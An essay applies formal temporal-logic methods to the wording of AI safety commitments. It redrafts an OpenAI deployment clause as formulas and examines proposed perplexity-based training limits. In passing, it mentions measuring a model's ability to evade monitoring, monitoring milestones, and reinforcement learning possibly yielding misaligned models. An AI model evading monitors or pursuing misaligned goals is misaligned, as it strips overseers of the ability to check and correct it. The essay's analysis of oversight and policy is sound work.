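A lift might be required to arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. This requirement fits in one English sentence, but its temporal logic formula needs five nested "untils". In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett argued that such formulas were keeping engineers from using model checkers, and proposed a catalogue of ready-made patterns. An engineer chooses a pattern for what must happen and a scope for the part of the system's run to which it applies, then copies the corresponding formula.

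To test whether the catalogue covered the requirements people actually write, they collected 555 from at least 35 sources, on subjects from avionics to databases. Of these, 511 (92%) fitted a pattern. The last column of the table shows how an outsider matched policy clauses to the same patterns.

| Pattern | Meaning | Requirements | A policy clause of this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Whenever P happens, Q follows | 245 | Anthropic's analysis after finding a risky internal model |
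| Universality | P holds throughout | 119 | Anthropic's promise to maintain its protections |
| Absence | P never happens | 85 | Anthropic's promise not to gag its staff by contract |
| Precedence | P happens only if Q came first | 26 | Google's release only after its governance body accepts the risk |
| Existence | P happens at least once | 26 | Anthropic's plan to share policy recommendations |
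| Other patterns | Counts and longer sequences | 10 | – |
| No pattern | – | 44 | – |

The sample wasn't random, since the researchers, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the requirements. But the three most common patterns ranked in the same order in the requirements written by other people. Dwyer and colleagues ran no experiments to test whether the catalogue helps people write faster or make fewer mistakes. They noticed that about ten of the collected formulas were clearly wrong, because they either didn't match their own descriptions or made no sense.

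Only 73 of the requirements that fitted a pattern applied to just part of a run, and 44 of those were prohibitions. A ban on releasing a model before it has safeguards is also a prohibition for part of a run, so the choice of scope matters. Two of the five scopes in the catalogue sound almost the same in English. One is "between Q and R". The other is "after Q until R". A prohibition with the first scope applies only if R does eventually come, whereas with the second it applies even if R never comes:

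Between: G ((crossing ∧ F safeguarded) → (¬public U safeguarded))

After-until: G (crossing → (¬public W safeguarded))

Suppose a policy forbids release "between the crossing of the threshold and the arrival of safeguards". Under the catalogue's definition, a company that never builds safeguards may release the model straight away, because a period counts only if it ends. A drafter can avoid this unintended result by writing "after the crossing, and until safeguards arrive".

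The catalogue also defines a scope as including its first moment but not its last, so a company could release the model on the day the safeguards arrive. A policy should also specify whether its start and end points are included if a single day could matter.

The original patterns treat states and events alike. *Events in Property Patterns* extended them to cover events, which it defines as changes in a variable's value. The invented statement *crossing* is an event in this sense.

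### Requirements that pass without being tested

A chip designer might require that every request eventually gets an answer, G (request → F answered). If no request can ever arrive, the design meets this requirement vacuously, and a model checker will still report that it passes. In "Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking" (2001), Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the description of the chip's environment.

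Their test replaces part of the formula with something that can't be true, then runs the check again. If F answered becomes "false", the example turns into G (request → false), which means no request ever comes. If the design still passes, the first result didn't depend on the answers. When a formula passes properly, the method can also produce a witness, a sample run in which a request arrives and is answered. The designer can use the witness to check whether the formula means what it should.

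An auditor could run the same test on a company's record. OpenAI reads its clause on misalignment safeguards as requiring them only for models with long-range autonomy. If GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, the clause, read this way, holds even with "false" in place of the safeguards. The auditor should then report that OpenAI kept the promise but that the case didn't test it, which is more informative than a plain pass.

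In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues point out that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and that a thorough search for them can take a long time and produce results that don't interest the user. Vacuity can be harmless in an if-then commitment too, but a clause is suspect if nobody can describe a plausible course of events that would trigger it. Companies could address this with little effort by printing a witness beside each clause, a short hypothetical scenario in which the trigger occurs and the company does what it promised.

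### How people misread formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examines how common mistakes in temporal logic are. Two members of the team had attended a talk in which a roboticist introduced the logic and made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though some of the audience knew the logic. In the study's first round, 90 students on a university logic course wrote and answered questions about simple devices, such as a panel with red, green and blue lights. The team then put the most revealing questions to 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used the logic, and 11 later students who explained their thinking aloud.

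| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English: wrong answers | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Put English into a formula: wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The researchers wrote only two formulas each, so their 28% is based on 58 answers. Even so, writing, which is the drafter's task, was harder than reading for all three groups.

The most common mistake was leaving out an "always", which happened in at least one answer to every writing question. For example, "whenever x happens, y holds from then on" needs two, G (x → G y), but people wrote G (x → y). In a safety policy, this mistake would turn a permanent duty into one that ends when the model loses its dangerous ability. An added word can also mislead. One question in the first round began "If x1 is ever true at some point, x2 must always be true". A word-for-word translation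 with *above* and *safeguarded* would be F above → G safeguarded. In the invented history, that would require safeguards from month 1, because the model crosses the threshold in month 3.

Readers had the most trouble with "until", written U. U requires the awaited event to happen, but half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, read it as allowing the event never to happen, as "until" often does in ordinary English. Some also thought that "red until green" requires the red light to go off when the green one comes on, but the formula doesn't require this. If OpenAI published its halt clause as a formula with U, many trained readers would take it for a weaker promise that doesn't guarantee the awaited event.

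Some wrong answers were reasonable. Greenman and colleagues meant "blue will turn on" to be true if the blue light is on now or later, but several students wrote that the light is off now and on later. The researchers blamed the question. The phrase "when a model reaches the threshold" is similarly unclear about whether it refers to a state or an event.

People did much better when they only had to decide whether one specific history satisfied a given formula. The researchers showed a misconception in only 4 of 116 such judgements. The students did so in about 64 of 513, partly because of a confusing notation. This suggests a way to test a draft policy without writing a formula. The drafter can write five or six short histories, decide which ones ought to count as breaches, and ask colleagues who haven't seen those decisions to apply the text. If they disagree, the text needs work.

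### Structured English

Engineers at NASA took a different route and restricted the English. Their Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, accepts sentences with up to six parts in a fixed order: the scope, the condition, the component that has to act, the word "shall", the timing and the response. The software turns the sentence into a formula and explains it with a diagram. OpenAI's rule on security alerts would look roughly like this:

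*Upon alert, the response team shall within 30 minutes satisfy cleared or paused.*

Every sentence must name a component, so the writer has to specify who must act. Timing is optional, but if the writer leaves it out, FRET treats it as "eventually", which at least makes the missing deadline visible. FRET also gives fixed meanings to the words that introduce conditions. "Upon", "when" and "if" introduce a condition that triggers the requirement when it becomes true, while "whenever" introduces one that triggers it for as long as the condition holds.

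The drawback of this style is that readers have to know its conventions. A member of the public wouldn't guess that "when" and "whenever" impose different duties, so a company that borrowed the style would have to explain it in the policy. FRET also accepts any name for a condition or a response, so *The company shall always satisfy risks_acceptable* is valid, even though it is no easier to check than the English it replaced.

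### Translation by language models

A company could also write in ordinary English and have a language model translate it into a formula. According to *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), the best systems were already near perfect on the tests then in use. Those tests left out grounding, which is tying each phrase to a defined statement about the world.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) included grounding, and GPT-4o got the meaning right in only 8.3% of cases. With five worked examples, it produced well-formed formulas more often (78.2% instead of 67.4%) but got the meaning right in only 14.7% of cases. Its main errors were using names for statements that didn't match the ones supplied and making up new ones. GPT-4o was an old model by then, and newer models would surely score higher. A translator could easily make the same kind of error with a policy when deciding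 whether "deployed", "released" and "made available" are one statement or three.

The most thorough recent test first varies the logic without testing grounding, the ability to tie words to things such as places. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 897 different formulas at random and added 578 rewritten versions. Fixed rules turned each of the 1,475 formulas into stiff English, which three language models then paraphrased. Five other models had to recover a formula with the same meaning. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at about 68%, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 63%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complicated, but the length of the English sentence mattered much less. On instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, which did require grounding, Opus 4.7 scored 48%.

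These figures probably understate how well a current model would do with a safety policy. Both companies have since released stronger models. The random formulas also had up to 80 parts, with temporal operators nested up to nine deep, whereas G ((above ∧ public) → safeguarded) has six parts and one temporal operator.

The paraphrasing errors in the study should worry drafters more than the translation scores. The paraphrasing models had strict instructions to keep the exact meaning, but when people reviewed the paraphrases that none of the five translators had got right, they rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases. The average score then rose by about ten points, so much of the apparent translation error came from faulty English paraphrases. A communications team that polishes a policy "without changing the meaning" is doing the same job as those models, and someone should check the result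 in the same way.

Bayat and colleagues' system has a sensible safeguard. After a model produces a formula, fixed rules turn it back into stiff but faithful English, and the user has to confirm that sentence before anything else happens. A language model may add an explanation, but the user approves the rule-based sentence. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) requires every admissible reading of an ambiguous requirement, which is also a good idea. For a company, the list of readings would be more useful than any one formula, since its lawyers could strike out unintended ones before publication.

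### What a checkable commitment has to state

These studies and the disputes over the frameworks suggest seven things to settle in each clause:

1. Who acts, and who decides if people disagree.
2. What triggers the duty, and whether the trigger is a state or an event.
3. What the duty is, in terms of something that a person could observe.
4. The deadline, even if it is "at once".
5. The release condition, including what happens if it never comes true.
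6. What evidence will show that the company did its duty, who keeps it and who may see it.
7. What a revision does to duties that have already begun.

Engineers can help least with the last item, because a chip can't influence its own specification. The sixth item is also less of a problem for them, since they can usually probe the chip or read its log.

### OpenAI's clause on High models, rewritten

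OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states its central promise about High models five times, and the wording varies. In the introduction, OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". The opening page instead refers to having built safeguards "to sufficiently minimize" the risks, which could be true even if the safeguards don't work. A later statement adds that the safeguards must be "robust and effective". In all five, OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model before it has dealt well enough with the risk of severe harm.

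The following rewrite is an outsider's draft that OpenAI has not endorsed, and the numbers of days in it are only examples. It covers misuse by outside users and leaves OpenAI's duties about security and internal use to separate clauses.

> 1. This clause applies separately to each version of a model, for biological and chemical capabilities and for cybersecurity capabilities.
> 2. OpenAI will treat a version as High on every day that its Safety Advisory Group has no written finding in force that the version is below the High threshold.
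> 3. While OpenAI treats a version as High, it will not begin or resume offering that version to anyone outside the company, except testers under contract, unless adequate safeguards are working that day.
> 4. If OpenAI is offering a version it treats as High and adequate safeguards are not working, within 7 days it will restore them, withdraw the version, or obtain a finding that the version is below the threshold.
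> 5. Safeguards are adequate only if OpenAI's leadership has signed a dated decision that they sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, with the Safety Advisory Group's written opinion attached. They are working only if the system's log shows that they are. OpenAI will keep these documents and show them to an outside auditor every year.
> 6. A change that weakens this clause takes effect no sooner than 90 days after OpenAI publishes it, and applies only to versions first offered after it takes effect.

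For the formulas, let *launched* be true only on a day when OpenAI begins or resumes offering the version. *Safeguarded* means that adequate safeguards are working, *public* that the version is on offer, and *unexcluded* that OpenAI has to treat it as High. With time in days, points 3, 4 and the notice period in point 6 become:

Release: G (launched → (safeguarded ∨ ¬unexcluded))

Repair: G ((public ∧ unexcluded ∧ ¬safeguarded) → F≤7 (safeguarded ∨ ¬public ∨ ¬unexcluded))

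Notice: G (weakened → O≥90 announced)

To apply them to the invented history, we assume that each monthly entry is true on every day of that month, and that the company had a written finding on file in months 1 to 4 and again from month 11.

| Part | Result after 12 months | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No breach | The company launches the model in month 8, and the safeguards have been working since month 7 |
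| Repair | Breach on the eighth day of month 10 | The safeguards lapse on the first day, and seven days later the company has neither restored them nor withdrawn the model |
| Notice | Unknown | The company rewrites its policy in month 12, but the history doesn't record when it announced the change or whether the change weakens this clause |

The company has therefore broken the rewritten clause, whatever the missing announcement date is. By month 7, it had permanently satisfied the original clause, read as ¬public W safeguarded. The release part also passes the IBM test, because replacing *safeguarded* with "false" makes the formula fail in month 8. The safeguards therefore made that launch acceptable.

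Testing the repair formula on other histories shows that a company could switch its safeguards off for seven days, on for one, and off for another seven without ever being in breach. A limit on total downtime, such as ten days in any year, would prevent this.

### What the original left open

Some parts of the rewrite only pick one meaning of OpenAI's words. Others add duties that aren't in the framework, and OpenAI might have good reasons to refuse them.

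| Open question | OpenAI's text | The rewrite | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which capabilities? | All High models in the general clause, but the detailed table has no deployment safeguards for AI self-improvement | Biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity | Picks a meaning |
| What is deployment? | "Deployed" in the general clause, "external deployment" in the table | Offering the version outside the company, except to contracted testers | Picks a meaning |
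| What starts the duty? | The model reaches or crosses the threshold | There is no written finding that it is below | Adds a duty |
| Does the duty continue after release? | "Until" and "before" suggest not, "for external deployment" suggests so | Yes | Picks the stricter meaning |
| Who decides? | The advisory group assesses and the leadership decides | The same, with signed and dated documents | Adds evidence |
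| What if safeguards fail? | OpenAI reviews whether they are sufficient | Seven days to restore them, withdraw the version or clear it | Adds a duty |
| What does a revision change? | Nothing on models already released | 90 days' notice, and the old clause still covers older versions | Adds a duty |

The meaning of "deployment" has become less clear since OpenAI wrote the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as three separate stages. If "deployed" in the general clause includes internal use, that clause commits OpenAI to much more than the table does.

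The row on who decides doesn't show a real disagreement about what the promise is. OpenAI's leadership may accept any remaining risk, and can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. The rewrite keeps that arrangement and only requires a dated record if the leadership releases a model against the group's advice. A stricter clause would require both to agree, but that would take power away from the leadership, which goes beyond clarifying the promise.

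The trigger in point 2 puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, so the company never benefits from a missing document. But it doesn't protect against an advisory group that is confident and wrong. In months 3 and 4 of the invented history, point 3 would have allowed OpenAI to release the dangerous model without safeguards.

### "Sufficiently minimize"

Point 5 still contains OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A temporal operator can specify when someone must have judged that this standard is met and how long that judgement stays in force, but neither the operator nor the log can establish whether the judgement is right.

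The framework doesn't define the phrase precisely. According to its appendix, OpenAI can show that safeguards against misuse sufficiently minimize the risk by showing that all "plausible known" ways of causing severe harm are "sufficiently addressed", which uses "sufficiently" to explain itself. This narrows the question a little, because OpenAI has to list the known ways and address each one, but it leaves out any that nobody has thought of. The answer can also change while the safeguards stay the same, because the advisory group takes into account the risk from other companies' models. Safeguards that were insufficient in March might be sufficient in June because a rival has released a riskier model.

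Other terms in the clause have the same problem. OpenAI gives figures for "severe harm", but the clause concerns the chance of such harm, which nobody can look up in a record. The High threshold depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice or can attack "reasonably hardened" targets.

OpenAI could make the judgement easier to check by publishing the level that each safeguard has to reach before it runs the tests. It already sets these levels and chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness. Its examples of measures include how long it takes to fix a newly discovered way round the model's refusals, and how many accounts its testers can create without detection. With the levels published, an auditor could compare each result with the level set for it, and critics who thought the levels were too low could say so before the release.

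## Whether exact wording is worth its costs

If OpenAI published the level that each safeguard has to reach, critics could hold the company to those levels. But some of the levels might turn out to be wrong, and staff might start working to pass the tests instead of to stop attackers. The argument for accepting such costs runs as follows:

1. A promise constrains a company only if someone can recognize a breach.
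2. Nobody can recognize a breach unless the promise refers to observable things and its time words have a settled reading.
3. Many clauses in the current frameworks fail on one count or both.
4. The companies should therefore reword them.

There is little doubt that many clauses are inexact. "Sufficiently minimize" names no standard that an observer could look up, and "until" has several readings. Clauses about publishing reports do better, since most specify a number of days or months. The rest of the argument is easier to dispute.

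### Promises that steer a company from inside

A promise can change what a company does even if no outsider ever checks it. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had wanted its policy to be an "internal forcing function" that would make staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. Anthropic says this worked. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate filters for users' messages and the model's answers. A manager who asks for twenty engineers to build a filter is more likely to get them if the company can't release its next model without the filter.

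This is a good objection, but the example also shows the value of detail. In 2023 Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in significant detail and left the later levels largely undefined, so the success it cites came from a level it had defined. The comparison is imperfect, because the later levels were also further away and harder to reach. Still, staff can hardly plan a budget around an unwritten requirement, and they have to be able to tell what would count as a breach, even if the public can't.

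Employees can also steer a company most effectively while its leadership wants to be steered. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause would have mattered most when pausing was hard, and an employee who pointed to the text then would have been arguing with people who could rewrite it. So it is roughly right that a promise constrains a company only if someone, including staff, can recognize a breach. For the promises that are hardest to keep, outsiders need to be able to recognize a breach too.

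### Rules, standards and judges

Courts regularly decide whether a driver took reasonable care, though they have no formula for "reasonable". The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that some vagueness is unavoidable. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle or roller skates. Hart called this the open texture of general words. A drafter could try to settle every case in advance, but would then be deciding cases that nobody has thought about yet. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. An exact list of forbidden answers from that year would have been little help with an agent that breaks into another company's servers.

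"Rules Versus Standards" (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, treats the choice between rules and standards as mainly one of timing. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, gets its content before anyone drives, while a standard, such as a ban on excessive speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court judges a particular case. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply, and also more to obey because drivers have to guess how a court will rule.

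Suppose a company needs 60 working days to draft a rule and 10 to draft a standard, and that each application takes 1 day under the rule and 6 under the standard. After ten applications, both have taken 70 days in total, and from then on the rule takes less time overall. By this reasoning, companies should have rules for things they do often, such as releasing models and responding to alerts. A standard may be better for something rare and hard to foresee, such as a model that opens up a new route to mass harm.

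A vague word like "reasonable" is a problem because someone has to decide later what it requires. A court hears both sides, has no stake in the result, and gives reasons that guide later cases. Under a voluntary policy, the company that made the promise usually decides, often after learning what it would lose under a strict reading. California's law may eventually let judges decide, but only for the documents it covers.

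A company could imitate some of what courts do. OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical works a little like the first decision in a line of cases. If OpenAI later declined to designate a model with the same abilities, critics could cite Astra.

Anthropic has a plan that would add some independence. It announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of AI research that AI performs. People with that much access could apply a vague standard sensibly. The public would still have to take a lot on trust, because much of the evidence is commercially sensitive. When METR assessed the acceleration of Anthropic's research,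 Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could speed up other developers.

An independent judge can therefore recognize a breach even when the wording is not settled. But if a company keeps its terms vague and also judges itself, outsiders have neither settled wording nor an independent judge to rely on.

### Arguments in place of lists

Another alternative to exact wording is to require developers to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic has moved from set lists of tests and controls towards strong arguments that a risk is low or contained. One of its reasons is that in 2023 it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. Another is that testing often can't show conclusively whether a model has crossed a preset level.

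Anthropic had not yet developed its Constitutional Classifier filters in 2023, so a list of controls from that year couldn't have required them, whereas a duty to show that the risk was contained could have led to them. Lists of tests also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

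OpenAI took a similar step in September 2026, when it wrote that its safety documentation for frontier training runs should ideally amount to safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admitted that making AI safety cases as rigorous would be hard, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. An AI company has to argue about a system whose abilities it is still discovering, without the long experience of similar machines that aircraft engineers can draw on.

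There is no fixed standard for how good an argument must be, so a company under pressure can always write a longer one. Outside experts can often recognize a weak argument anyway, as METR did with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. But a company that promises only to publish an argument keeps its promise even if the argument is poor, so the promise also has to specify who must accept the argument.

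### A limit measured in perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed something much closer to a speed limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that companies should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

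loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss (also called log-perplexity) is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that companies may not be testing for them.

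That ignorance is the best argument for the measure, because a threshold for biological weapons covers only dangers its drafter thought of, while loss tracks something more general. This gives Pachocki a partial answer to the worry about fixing the wrong test too early. Developers can also follow a model's loss during training and stop before it reaches a limit.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central clause. Developers would commit to not crossing a limit "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the systems that monitor a model's written reasoning. With *crossed* true once a company has trained a model past the limit, one reading is:

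¬crossed W milestone

The limit becomes exact as soon as someone picks a number and a way to measure it, but the release condition is still vague. "Our ability" could mean the whole industry's or one company's. If OpenAI invented a better monitor and kept it secret, its rivals wouldn't know whether they were free to continue. Reaching the milestone also ends the duty for good. Pachocki expects the main current methods of auditing models to degrade further, so a company could plausibly reach a milestone in March and lose the ability by September.

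Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. "Still" suggests a continuing duty. If *below* is true whenever a company is using a model whose loss is under the limit, that duty is:

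G (below → monitorable)

Under this reading, a company that lost the ability to monitor such a model would have to stop using it. The choice between the two formulas doesn't depend on perplexity, and OpenAI could make it before anyone agreed on a number. Altman and Brockman also left open where the first limit should be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

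### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things.

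*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. The limits in the last two columns are invented.

| Model | Loss | Capability score | Caught by a limit of 0.89 on loss? | Caught if a score above 140 also counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
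| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Yes | Yes |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss could have allowed most of the progress between the two models.

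According to Kaplan, loss usually provides "a lower bound" on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A model with a very low loss is likely to be capable, but one with a higher loss may be capable too. Respecting the limit on loss would therefore show little about how dangerous a company's models were, and the public would be worse off mistaking the limit for a guarantee than knowing it had no guarantee.

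The last column of the table suggests a remedy. A measure that gives only a lower bound can safely start a duty, but it shouldn't be enough to clear a model. If the trigger joins several measures with "or", adding a measure can only widen the trigger, and a company that wants to avoid the duty has to avoid setting off any of them. A wider trigger also catches more models that are harmless. Kaplan's own proposal would also use several measures, tracking capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

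### Getting round the number

Companies could also manipulate the loss itself. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a contrived example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but the model could still be extremely capable.

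A version that is harder to spot would give tokens containing a Z a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of zero. Each such token would add 100 to the sum, so if one token in a thousand contained a Z, the average would rise by about 0.1. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then have a reported loss of 0.78, comfortably above a minimum of 0.70.

Even honest companies can get misleading results, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose that two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, so that the sum of the negative logarithms is 117 for both. One company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180:

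117 / 130 = 0.90

117 / 180 = 0.65

If the limit is 0.70, only the second company has crossed it. Dividing by the number of words gives both companies 1.17, so this problem is fairly easy to solve. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared set of test data without much trouble.

Cheating is much harder to define. A company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, which would change what the loss means. It might do this for a good technical reason or to avoid the limit. Larsen and colleagues want auditors who can read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Those auditors would need a general ban on gaming the measure, and such a ban is itself a vague standard.

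A limit can also have bad effects when companies obey it. Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned models. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a limit ends. A company could keep discovering better training methods without using them. If those methods would have lowered its loss by 0.01 a month, after a year under the limit its next model's loss could fall by 0.12 in one step. An alert threshold designed for steady growth would give no warning of this. They still support the proposal because they expect people to notice the worst cheating and amend the standard. They also consider perplexity harder to game than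 a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is at least a concrete measure.

### Exact times around open judgements

The dispute over perplexity is a good reason not to replace "sufficiently minimize" with the first available number. But nearly all the objections are about measuring capability. A company that writes "whenever" instead of "until", or names a date, doesn't commit to any theory of what makes a model dangerous. It might choose a bad deadline, as Anthropic thought it had with its three-month testing interval, but it can discover the mistake and publish a better one.

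Exact timing also works with safety cases. Suppose that *running* is true while a particular training run is under way, and *accepted* is true on a day when named reviewers accept a safety case for that run. With time in days, a company could promise:

G (running → O≤90 accepted)

The reviewers can consider any evidence, including evidence of dangers nobody had thought of when the company wrote its policy. An auditor only has to check that they accepted a case in the last 90 days. Without the time limit, a case from the start of the run would be enough indefinitely, even if the model had since gained dangerous abilities. The formula doesn't prevent the reviewers from accepting a weak case, so their independence matters more than the choice of 90 days.

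A recent proposal by Amodei has an exact time and an open term in the same clause. As Faisal describes it, companies would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. With d for the number of days, and *used* for such use:

G (trained → G≤d ¬used)

Anyone with the records could count the days, but they would first have to decide what qualifies as AI research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address the closely related problem of defining which uses of computing power improve AI capabilities. They want a definition that still works if companies relabel their projects and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

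The simplest definition that meets Westover and Sheffield's requirements counts everything an AI company does. They reject it because they want companies to be free to spend their remaining computing power on safety research and to give outsiders access to their models. Each exception makes the definition fairer but gives a company another label it could use to exempt its projects. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development if the definition proves too hard to apply. A company that wants to keep such exceptions could instead require an outside reviewer to decide whether a project qualifies before it starts.
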